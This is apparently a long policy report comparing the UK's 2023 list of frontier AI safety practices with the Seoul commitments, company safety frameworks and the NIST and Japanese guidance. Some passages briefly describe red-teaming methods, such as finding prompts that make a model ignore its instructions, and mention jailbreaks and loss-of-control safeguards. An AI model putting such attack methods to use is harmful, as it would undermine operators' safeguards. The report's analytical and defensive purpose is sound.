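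When every practice counts equally, a subject's weight depends on how many practices the government divided it into. Security has eight practices and 19% of the points, twice as much as evaluation. The three practices on identifying AI-generated material, which mostly encourage companies to research and explore, are worth 6 points, nearly as many as evaluation. The practice on outside evaluators, which has eight instructions, is worth 2 points, the same as the one-sentence practice on sharing research.

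If the government had made each of its eight instructions on outside evaluators a separate practice, evaluation would have 11 practices and the maximum would be 98 points. The company that failed evaluation and met everything else would still have 76 points, but this change to the list would lower its grade by two letters, to a C (77.6%).

A reviewer could correct for this in several ways. The table applies them to two imaginary companies, each of which fails one process completely and meets all the other practices.

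| How the reviewer counts | Fails only evaluation | Fails only identifiers of AI-made material |
|---|---|---|
| Every practice equally | 90.5%, A | 92.9%, A |
| Every process equally | 88.9%, B | 88.9%, B |
| Every process equally, except that capability scaling, evaluation and security count double | 83.3%, B | 91.7%, A |
| Every practice equally, but no grade above D for a company with less than half the points in any of those three processes | 90.5%, reduced to D | 92.9%, A |

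Counting every process equally is also arbitrary, because it gives watermarks as much weight as testing. Giving some processes double weight is better, but the reviewer has to justify the choice. The OECD, which publishes composite indexes of government performance, asks expert groups for advice on weights and checks the results statistically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) weights individual criteria by importance but gives its four broad areas equal weight. It is worth recalculating the totals with different weights to see whether the ranking changes. The Leverhulme group published its spreadsheet, so readers can change the scores and see the effect.

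Even with sensible weights, an average allows good marks in one area to make up for a complete failure in another. Requiring a minimum mark in some areas prevents this, and evaluation is a good candidate because many other processes depend on its results. A reviewer could also publish the nine marks without a total. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives both an overall grade and a grade for each area, so readers can see that Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety.

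Reviewers also need a rule for practices that do not seem to apply. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of 16 companies full marks for watermarking sound and images, often because the company made no models that produce either. Those companies had done nothing to earn the points, so "not applicable" would have been a better mark, with the points removed from the maximum. Meta's case is different because people can misuse a model that Meta has given away. When a company chooses a form of release that makes a safeguard impossible, the danger remains, so a zero is fair.

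### Written policies and actual conduct

The Leverhulme group scored what companies had written, so a company could score well for a process that it ran badly. The government had asked the companies to outline their policies in nine areas, not to answer 42 questions, so a company may also have followed a practice without thinking to mention it.

Vulnerability reporting is one of the few areas where an outsider can easily check what a company does. A vulnerability is a weakness in a model or its surrounding software, such as a prompt that gets round the safeguards. The UK Government wanted companies to set up public, user-friendly ways to report vulnerabilities, and considered it crucial that these channels "function effectively". A company that has a good policy but doesn't read the reports it receives would not meet the practice.

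In February 2024, a reviewer writing in a personal capacity examined the procedures of 15 companies, checked whether they worked by submitting test reports, and gave each company a mark out of 20. The reviewer marked Google DeepMind separately from the rest of Google, making 16 marks in all.

Google and Nvidia scored 20, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 18. Nine of the 16 companies scored 12 or lower. A company could have earned 17 points by listing an email address and answering the messages sent to it, but only four scored higher than that. Companies handled ordinary cybersecurity reports much better than reports about model behaviour. The reviewer could find a press contact for every company within minutes, so the companies evidently knew how to make themselves easy to reach.

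The results are quite different from the Leverhulme ranking. Anthropic, which had come first on paper, scored 13. OpenAI scored 12 and Amazon 6. Meta, which had come last on paper, scored 14. These results suggest that a company's total on paper is a poor guide to whether any particular process works. They don't show that Meta was safer than Anthropic overall, because the test covered only a small part of the list.

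Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, part of its reply to the government, shows how a written policy can sound better than it is. It opens by calling for a "responsible disclosure process" through which developers would tell one another about risks and ways to reduce them. That would be useful, but a member of the public who finds a way round a model's safeguards needs an address to report it to.

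The test was limited because one person designed and marked it, and because a company might treat a real emergency differently from a test report. But later research suggests that the problem was widespread. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House pledge to reward outsiders who report flaws, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

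*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 firms and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Many excluded jailbreaks, which the government listed first among the vulnerabilities companies could accept reports about. Most of the 264 firms do not build frontier models, so the government did not expect them to follow the list.

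Only a few of the practices are easy to check from outside. Anyone can see whether a company published a model card on the day it released a model, and a researcher can test whether a watermark survives editing. Outsiders cannot see how a company screens its staff or whether it could withdraw a model within an hour, so the company has to supply evidence. The government suggested periodic dry runs of a withdrawal, and a dated record of one would be better evidence than a written promise to be ready.

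A reviewer could therefore give each practice two marks, one for the company's promise and one for evidence that it keeps the promise. The second mark would often have to be "unknown". Two marks would be less satisfying than a single percentage, but they would show where the company needs to produce evidence and where an outside evaluator should look.

### Soares and Gray on the nine requests

Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, writing for MIRI just before the summit, also ranked the six companies. They judged whether the policies were good, whereas the Leverhulme group had checked them against the list. Soares put Anthropic first, closely followed by OpenAI, and Gray considered the two roughly equal. Both placed Google DeepMind third, then Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though Soares would have given all six an F.

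A company can satisfy a checklist's practice on risk assessment in general terms without considering the worst risks. The review gave Google DeepMind and Microsoft the same score, 75%, but Gray and Soares disagreed. Gray noticed that Google DeepMind had considered whether a model could help someone assemble a biological weapon, while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. This argument changed the mind of Soares, who had originally preferred Microsoft's answers.

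Gray doubted that written answers could support much of a comparison. One company offered up to $15,000 for reporting a bug and another up to $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records.

Soares complained that independent risk assessment was missing from the nine requests sent to companies. The UK Government summarised each request in a sentence, and the one on evaluation does not mention outsiders. The list mentions outside evaluators, and it also provides for independent audits of training data and possibly an independent panel to oversee what a company discloses.

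The company would still add up the evidence and decide whether the total risk was acceptable, a decision Soares wanted to leave to his independent actuaries. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown report in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that Sunak said at the summit that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that governments should provide independent assurance. But AISI was not supposed to declare any system safe, so nobody had the job Soares described.

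He also wanted a plan for what he called "the brink", a situation in which tests reveal a serious danger and the leading companies announce that they cannot safely continue, but smaller groups are not far behind. A pause by the leaders would then achieve little unless somebody could stop the others.

The list includes contingency plans, such as preparing to pause training and rehearsing the withdrawal of a model, but these are plans for a single company and do not settle what happens if a competitor carries on. Soares's objection is therefore correct. However, he addressed it to governments, and a list of practices for individual companies was unlikely to solve a problem that no company can solve alone.

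He disagreed more deeply with the idea of responsible scaling, under which companies keep building stronger systems unless they meet conditions they have specified for stopping. He wanted stopping to be the default, with companies specifying the conditions for continuing. Reporting to governments before training is closer to what he wanted, because the company has to justify the run before starting it, but the authorities would have no power to refuse.

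### The civil society letter

On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Its coordinators were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British trade unions, and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American and European trade union federations, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

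The letter, which the TUC published in full, complained that the summit concentrated on speculative dangers from future systems while people were already losing jobs because of decisions by algorithms, being unfairly profiled for loans, and living under biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. It also said that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected, while the companies that built the systems helped to shape the rules.

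The letter was about the summit and did not mention the list. The list addresses the first complaint rather better than the summit did. The government wanted companies to test models for bias, accept reports of discrimination, check whether training data represents people fairly, and work with outside researchers to study effects on employment. It also suggested drawing on the "lived experience of impacted communities". Several of these practices would apply if a bank used a frontier model to assess loans.

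However, the practices would not apply to most of the harms in the letter. Employers and police forces often use specialised systems that fall outside the definition of frontier AI, and a company could follow all 42 practices without affecting any of them. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's taskforce, defended the narrow scope by saying that frontier models are the most capable. Sunak conceded that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk yet but argued that the consequences would be "incredibly serious", as Computer Weekly reported. These are reasonable grounds for writing a list about frontier models, but not for making other systems wait for similar attention.

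The second complaint also applies to the list. The AI companies saw the document before publication, but the contributors the government thanked included no trade union or organisation representing people harmed by AI. The list mentions workers mainly in its advice on stopping staff from stealing or leaking a company's secrets.

An organisation could contribute to the list without approving of the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the bodies the government thanked, signed a statement reproduced in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. The signatories warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI could concentrate power further and produce rules that did not suit everyone else.

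## What the Seoul commitments kept, changed and dropped

Nearly seven months after the guidance came out, 16 companies turned some of its suggestions into promises. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks and to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. The two governments announced the commitments on 21 May at the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted as the successor to the Bletchley summit. Unlike ignoring the guidance, ignoring the commitments means breaking a promise, though it carries no penalty.

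### Sixteen companies and eight pledges

Nine of the signatories are headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The signatories include all seven companies that published policies at Donelan's request in 2023. Zhipu's signature extended the commitments to China, which had taken no part in the Bletchley testing agreement.

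Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models. Of the eight numbered pledges in the commitments, I to V concern managing risk, VI concerns accountability, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders.

- **I.** Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Consider how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, what outside evaluators found.
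- **II.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Check whether a model has crossed them and how close it is. Explain how the company chose them, and give examples.
- **III.** Explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds.
- **IV.** Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it. If safeguards cannot achieve that, do not develop or release the model at all.
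- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and take new standards and research into account.
- **VI.** Follow pledges I to V, keep internal governance under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
- **VII.** Tell the public how the company is carrying out the pledges, unless the harm from disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit. Share further details with trusted bodies, such as the company's own government, as appropriate.
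- **VIII.** Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's compliance with it.

Some of the Seoul pledges are easy to keep. For example, a company that involves no outsiders can meet pledge VIII by saying so. The companies' approaches to the pledges may also "evolve", as long as the companies publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them.

### The pledges beside the list

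The table compares the Seoul commitments with the UK government's 2023 suggestions. Those suggestions were not binding, so "dropped" means only that the companies did not specifically promise to follow one of them.

| Subject | The list, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and testing | Before, during and after training, and in use | Throughout the model's life, but before and during training only "as appropriate" | Kept |
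| Thresholds | Observers with the same information would agree whether a model had met them | "It should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed them | Kept, less exactly |
| Early warning | Lower buffer thresholds | Monitoring how close a model is | Partly kept |
| Remaining risk | Reassess it once safeguards are in place | Continue only if it would stay below the threshold | Strengthened |
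| Pausing | Prepare to pause | Do not develop or release the model if safeguards are not enough | Strengthened |
| Publishing the policy | Suggested for thresholds and summaries | A framework by the Paris summit | Strengthened |
| Accountability | Named people, board approval, separate roles | Roles, responsibilities and resources | Kept in general terms |
| Kinds of harm | Includes bias and other societal harms | The framework concerns severe risks; societal risks are a subject for research | Narrowed |
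| Outside evaluators | Eight instructions on time, access and independence | Consider their results as appropriate; explain their role, if any | Weakened |
| Reaching a threshold | Tell governments then, and again before release | No specific promise | Dropped |
| Before training | Tell governments why the training run is safe enough | No specific promise | Dropped |
| Incidents and near misses | Report them to governments | No specific promise | Dropped |
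| Training data | Audit it, and let outsiders examine it | No promise | Dropped |

The biggest change concerns pausing. In 2023 the government advised companies to prepare for a pause, which they could do without ever pausing. At Seoul, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. However, each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below it, so a company that sets a very high threshold has promised very little.

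The pledge also fits some thresholds badly. Signatories may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk or in other ways, but pledge IV refers only to keeping *risk* below the threshold. Read literally, it would bar a company with capability thresholds from ever continuing with a model that had crossed one, however good its safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body for frontier developers, solves this by separating the two cases. A company needs effective safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold, and safeguards that bring the risk back down if it passes a risk threshold. This is sensible, but the brief also softens the promise by having the company take "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment", which could mean much less than not developing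 the model at all.

#### Home governments

In 2023 the British government wanted companies to inform any national or international body with a suitable mandate. The Seoul text refers instead to "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a company is headquartered. None of the 16 signatories is headquartered in Britain. AISI can still be one of the "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", but the home government decides whether it is. The White House's 2026 request that American companies keep new models from AISI was consistent with this part of the text.

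Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies' frameworks and found that some companies nevertheless promised to notify governments. Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection, and G42 promised to give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detailed information than it publishes. Google DeepMind only "aimed" to inform the authorities, and only if a model had reached one of the company's critical levels and posed a material risk to public safety.

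In August 2026, OpenAI informed everybody at once that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company published this conclusion the day after reaching it.

#### Warning before training

Pledge I includes risk assessment before training, where appropriate, but does not require the company to send the result to anyone. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) explains that evaluators can plan their work if they know when training will finish, and that governments told early can prepare for the model's release, for instance by strengthening cyber defences, briefing the police, warning schools and universities, or organising retraining for workers. Most of this cannot be done in time if the information arrives only at release.

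The two governments did not explain why the commitments left out so much of the list. The most likely reason is that companies from six countries had to accept the text. A company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi was unlikely to promise to report its training plans to London, and no company in the Leverhulme review had invited outsiders to examine its training data. The omission of incident reports is harder to explain, since a company could have sent them to its own government.

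### How far the list shaped the commitments

British officials had the opportunity to carry ideas from the list to Seoul. Their government co-hosted the summit and had promised in February 2024 to encourage companies to adopt scaling policies. It had also made these policies better known. *Scaling AI Safely*, a submission by the Federation of American Scientists to the US standards agency NIST, cited Britain's questions to companies before Bletchley as one sign that such policies were "here to stay".

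The Seoul definition of frontier AI almost certainly came from the British government. It is nearly identical to the one in the guidance, but the drafters changed "today's most advanced models" to "the most advanced models" and added systems alongside models. They could have found the wording in another of the government's papers for the Bletchley summit, so the match doesn't show that they used the guidance.

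The eight best practices in the preamble come instead from the eight White House commitments of July 2023, which they match subject by subject. The preamble also follows the American text in two places where the British list had departed from it. The companies again promise to "develop and deploy" ways to identify AI-made sound and images, and to build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges. The preamble leaves out the two processes that the British government had added, on misuse and training data.

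The numbered pledges could not have come from the White House commitments, which do not mention thresholds or pausing. They resemble the guidance's process on responsible capability scaling, with risk assessment first, then thresholds, safeguards, remaining risk and the possibility of stopping. However, companies had already published policies with the same elements, Anthropic before the guidance appeared and OpenAI (2023) on 18 December, five months before Seoul.

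The Seoul pledges on stopping are closer to Anthropic's original policy than to the British government's list. That policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The government had asked only for preparations. The pledges on thresholds are closer to the list, because both emphasise risk and how much of it remains after safeguards. However, "residual risk" is a standard term in risk management, so the drafters need not have taken it from the list.

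Public statements from the time do not settle the matter. In the UK government's press release from the end of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan credited the "Bletchley Effect" and described the companies' part as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the commitments were "a historic first". Neither statement mentions the list. The Frontier Model Forum based its brief on the commitments, its members' own frameworks and expert advice, and it recommended METR's work for early thinking on the subject.

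Most likely, British officials put capability scaling on the agenda at Seoul and the companies agreed to promises similar to ones some of them had already made. The list may have helped officials decide what to ask for. But the White House commitments and the companies' policies could have led to much the same text without it.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). That made 20 signatories. By December 2025 METR had counted 12 published frameworks, ten from the original signatories and one each from Magic and Nvidia.

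Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are neither among those six nor among METR's 12. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, so mainly American companies kept the promise that had made the commitments look global.

Six of the seven companies that the British government had approached in 2023 published a framework, compared with four of the nine other original signatories. The same seven had also made the first White House commitments, and most of them were large companies with staff to write such policies, so it would be wrong to credit the list with the difference.

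A company can also publish a framework without following the pledges. By METR's count, three of the 12 frameworks, from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, contain no capability thresholds. Companies could use another kind of threshold, but most chose capability thresholds.

Pledge IV, the central promise, covers both development and release. METR's lists show that by the end of 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks that clearly set conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Magic and Nvidia covered only development, while Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only release. Cohere covered neither.

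### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the French nonprofit SaferAI, measured the frameworks against a more demanding standard of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Each criterion received one of seven marks from 0% to 100%, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

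The table gives the scores from the latest version of the study, published in March 2026.

| Company | Governance | Safeguards | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
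| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median is 18%. Many of the criteria go beyond the Seoul commitments, so these figures do not show what share of their promises companies kept. For example, companies lost marks for having no executive in charge of risk, which none of them had promised at Seoul. The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet.

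It is fairer to compare each company with what others had managed. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best answers would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could copy much of their governance practice from one another or from banks. Good risk analysis is harder to copy, because even the best answers would score only 39%.

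The study has weaknesses. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study also covered only what companies had promised, not whether the promises were good or were kept. That explains some surprising results, such as Meta finishing just ahead of Google DeepMind. The website AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Several findings bear directly on the Seoul pledges. Companies had promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to seek advice from trusted outsiders. No framework documented how the company had decided how much risk to accept, and almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on that decision. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

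The companies' frameworks also omitted the subjects missing from the Seoul text. For example, the British government wanted evaluators to be free to discuss their results, but all 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the highest mark on halting development, 50%. OpenAI committed to stop developing a model with critical capabilities until it had adequate safeguards, but did not address withdrawing one already in use. Meta would stop only if a model could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it might not stop if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

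METR had not counted xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. Since two careful groups of readers disagree about whether xAI's framework contains such a promise, the public will have trouble telling whether the company has kept it.

### How the frameworks have changed

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. The first revisions were mostly small, but several weakened the promises.

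xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version left those thresholds out. xAI also replaced many uses of "would" with "may", and dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards. It had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share test results.

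Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The third version of its framework, from 2025, refers only to "historical rates". The company also removed the names of the internal councils responsible for decisions, and allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it would add little to the risk from competitors' models.

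Total risk can gradually rise if companies judge the risk of their models against competitors' models. Suppose every company may release a model that adds up to 10% to the risk from models already available. After ten such releases, the total could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the starting level, although nobody has broken the rule. The counterargument, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to the Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on as before. This is a reason for companies to agree on common limits, but a pledge gives the public little protection if it lapses when a competitor ignores it.

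#### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic made the most important change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger: the company would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive argued that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

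Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Outsiders could learn more about Anthropic's models from the reports than they could from the old policy, but the reports are not a substitute for a promise not to build dangerous models. Anthropic has since issued three smaller revisions, the latest in May 2026.

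It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. Pledge IV contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But the clause that lets approaches evolve refers to all eight pledges, and under it companies need only explain their changes in public. Anthropic (2026) did so in a long announcement. Google DeepMind and xAI had made smaller changes without clear explanations, which is harder to reconcile with that clause. If the clause does allow a company to abandon pledge IV, a company can drop the strongest promise made at Seoul whenever it chooses, as long as it explains why in public.

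#### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's April 2025 framework kept its commitment to halt. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It covers external reporting of serious incidents, one of the subjects the Seoul text left out. OpenAI (2026) described the 2025 framework as still the foundation of its approach.

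Three months later OpenAI was rewriting that framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of it dated from 2023, and that models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when the company wrote it. In August, OpenAI announced that it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In late September it was still working on a framework for its proposal to require safety documentation before such training continues. The requirement would be stricter than pledge IV because it would apply even if no test had shown a model to be over a threshold.

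The wording of these documents now has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes a firm promise to halt more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make the promise vague, because a company that says only that it "may" halt is much harder to fine.

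## The promised update and later guidance

The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that its list would need regular updating. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in February 2024, ministers promised to "update our emerging processes guide by the end of the year" as part of a wider effort to get AI companies to develop their safety policies. Ministers called the existing list a useful starting point for future frameworks in the UK and abroad.

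### What became of the promise

The government missed the deadline. In January 2026, more than a year after it, the history on the UK Government's page for the list still showed only the original publication on 27 October 2023. A notice identified the list as a policy paper of the Sunak government. Officials were still maintaining at least one other summit document. In February 2025 they added the new signatories to the page where the UK and Republic of Korea governments had published the Seoul commitments.

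The most likely reason is the change of government. Sunak called a general election the day after the Seoul commitments came out, and Labour won it on 4 July 2024. The new ministers wanted legislation. In October 2024 Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, was asked how the government would promote the safe use of AI. She said it planned binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful systems and a legal basis for AISI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on the website Parallel Parliament, which reproduces parliamentary records. She did not mention the list or the update, whose deadline was still eleven weeks away.

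By the following summer, ministers were holding companies to the Seoul commitments, which the companies had made themselves, and did not need the 2023 list. An MP asked whether the government would discuss with Google its compliance with those commitments. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records Clark's reply of 2 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers. She did not say whether Google had complied.

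The government did produce a successor to one part of the list, the process on security. In February 2024 ministers were considering a code of practice on the cyber security of AI, and the new government published one in January 2025. The code is voluntary and has 13 principles. It covers AI systems generally, so it is broader than the list's security process but focuses less on the theft of frontier model weights.

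### The nearest successor

The closest thing to an update of the whole list is a research paper, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), which summarised what companies, governments and researchers then thought about writing an effective safety framework. It is dated 5 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the deadline by which the Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks. The paper has no official force and was meant, much like the government's list, as an overview and a starting point for discussion.

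Their main recommendation concerns the structure of a framework, which they divide into three core areas:

- **Risk identification and assessment:** working out which severe risks a model could pose, and how serious they are.
- **Risk mitigation:** reducing those risks.
- **Governance:** organising the company so that it carries out the framework.

They then identify emerging practices in each area. This structure is more useful than the 2023 list of nine processes for someone writing a policy, because it follows the order of the work. That list puts watermarks and training data on the same level as capability scaling, and the reader has to work out how they fit together.

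The 2023 guidance made evaluation a separate process, with four targets that included societal harms such as bias. The newer paper, by Buhl and colleagues, treats assessment as one part of managing severe risks. A company that used only that paper would therefore have little reason to test whether its model gives worse career advice to poorer teenagers.

The titles differ by only a few words, but this is weak evidence that one document came from the other. The abstract presents the paper as a response to the Seoul commitments and does not mention the list. By 2025 a writer could also have found risk assessment, safeguards and accountability in the Seoul commitments, the companies' own frameworks or textbooks on risk management.

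The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for governments, cites the 2025 paper. Stelling and colleagues still cited the 2023 list when they assessed company frameworks in December 2025.

### The American drafts on misuse

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, covered some of the same topics in two drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in July 2024 and January 2025. Both drafts concern large general-purpose models that could be good at tasks such as designing weapons or hacking. Each has seven objectives, from identifying how people might misuse a model to disclosing how the developer manages that risk. The drafts leave out accidents, so they give little guidance on models that act against their developers' wishes.

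NIST's guidance is more precise than the UK government's about what to test. A developer first writes "threat profiles", which describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model would help with each task and what harm would follow. The developer then tests the tasks where the model would help, and compares its help with the tools criminals already have. The whole chain matters because a model may be excellent at one step of an attack that fails at another for lack of a laboratory.

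Like AISI, NIST recommends starting with cheap tests and trying hard to bring out a model's abilities. The second draft also has advice on testing that the 2023 list lacks:

- If a real attacker could spend more on bringing out the model's abilities than the testers did, allow for the gap when interpreting the result.
- If a red team attempts a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, make sure the substitute is no harder than the real thing. Otherwise the team may fail at the substitute although a criminal could succeed at the original.
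- Give the red team at least as much information as an attacker would have. If it has less time or expertise, make its task easier to compensate.

NIST also wanted developers to promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers test models in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. The UK government had wanted companies to accept reports from outsiders, but researchers may not send them if they fear a lawsuit.

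Some of the resemblances are superficial. The "margin of safety" that NIST recommends and the UK government's buffer thresholds address different risks. The UK buffer allows for a model that improves between two tests during training, while NIST's margin allows for attackers who learn more about a finished model after its release, so a company could easily need both.

The two governments' approaches to thresholds diverged. In its first draft, NIST wanted developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile, which is close to the British approach. In the second, it instead wanted them to match each expected capability to suitable safeguards, and mentioned only the organisation's "risk tolerances". This gives companies more flexibility but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when one should have stopped.

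NIST knew about the British exercise. An endnote in its first draft cites the policies that six companies had published for the Bletchley summit. The second draft drops that note, and neither draft's endnotes cite "Emerging processes" itself. The second draft suggests that developers align their reports with the White House pledges, a code of conduct from the G7 countries, and the Seoul commitments. It also cites AISI's testing software and a joint British and American test of an Anthropic model.

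A small group of experts who worked on several of the documents may explain some of the similarity, since they could have carried ideas from one government to another without citations. GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, contributed to the British list. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, contains the comments the centre later sent NIST on the agency's first draft. Marie Buhl, one of those colleagues, went on to write the 2025 paper.

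The drafts have no legal force either. NIST accepted comments on the second until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). By then President Trump had revoked the executive order from which NIST took its definition of dual-use foundation models. Testers can still use the technical advice because it does not depend on the order.

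### Japan's guide to red teaming

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is for companies that build or provide systems based on language models, including those that buy the model from someone else. It is the most practical of these documents, with 15 steps for red teaming. The UK government had suggested red teaming but left the method to the company.

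The first five steps are preparation, including a budget, a test environment and a plan for whom to alert if something goes wrong. In the next five, the team works out how an attacker might harm this particular system, attempts the attack, and keeps records detailed enough to repeat it later. The last five cover the report, the repairs and a check that the repairs worked.

The attackers write up what they did, including the route they took, examples of successful prompts, why they counted an attack as a success and whether the system's operators noticed. The managers responsible for the system then write a final report on how the weakness could affect the business and how to fix it. If the attackers find something serious and urgent, they tell the people concerned at once instead of waiting for the report.

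The institute warns that automated attack tools mainly test individual prompts. If a company connects a chatbot to its customer database, a tool might find a prompt that makes the model ignore its instructions, but somebody who understands the system has to work out whether that prompt would also expose customers' addresses. The UK government wanted businesses that build models into their products to do this kind of testing, but the 2023 list contains almost nothing on how to do it.

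The guide is much less useful for deciding whether a new frontier model is too dangerous to release. It explains how to find and fix weaknesses in a system, and many dangerous capabilities are not weaknesses a company can fix.

Its reference list includes the UK government's introduction to AISI, the interim version of the international scientific report and NIST's first draft, but not the 2023 list. The institute took its explanation of "societal risks" from the introduction to AISI, so the British influence is documented, but it came from a different publication than the 2023 list.

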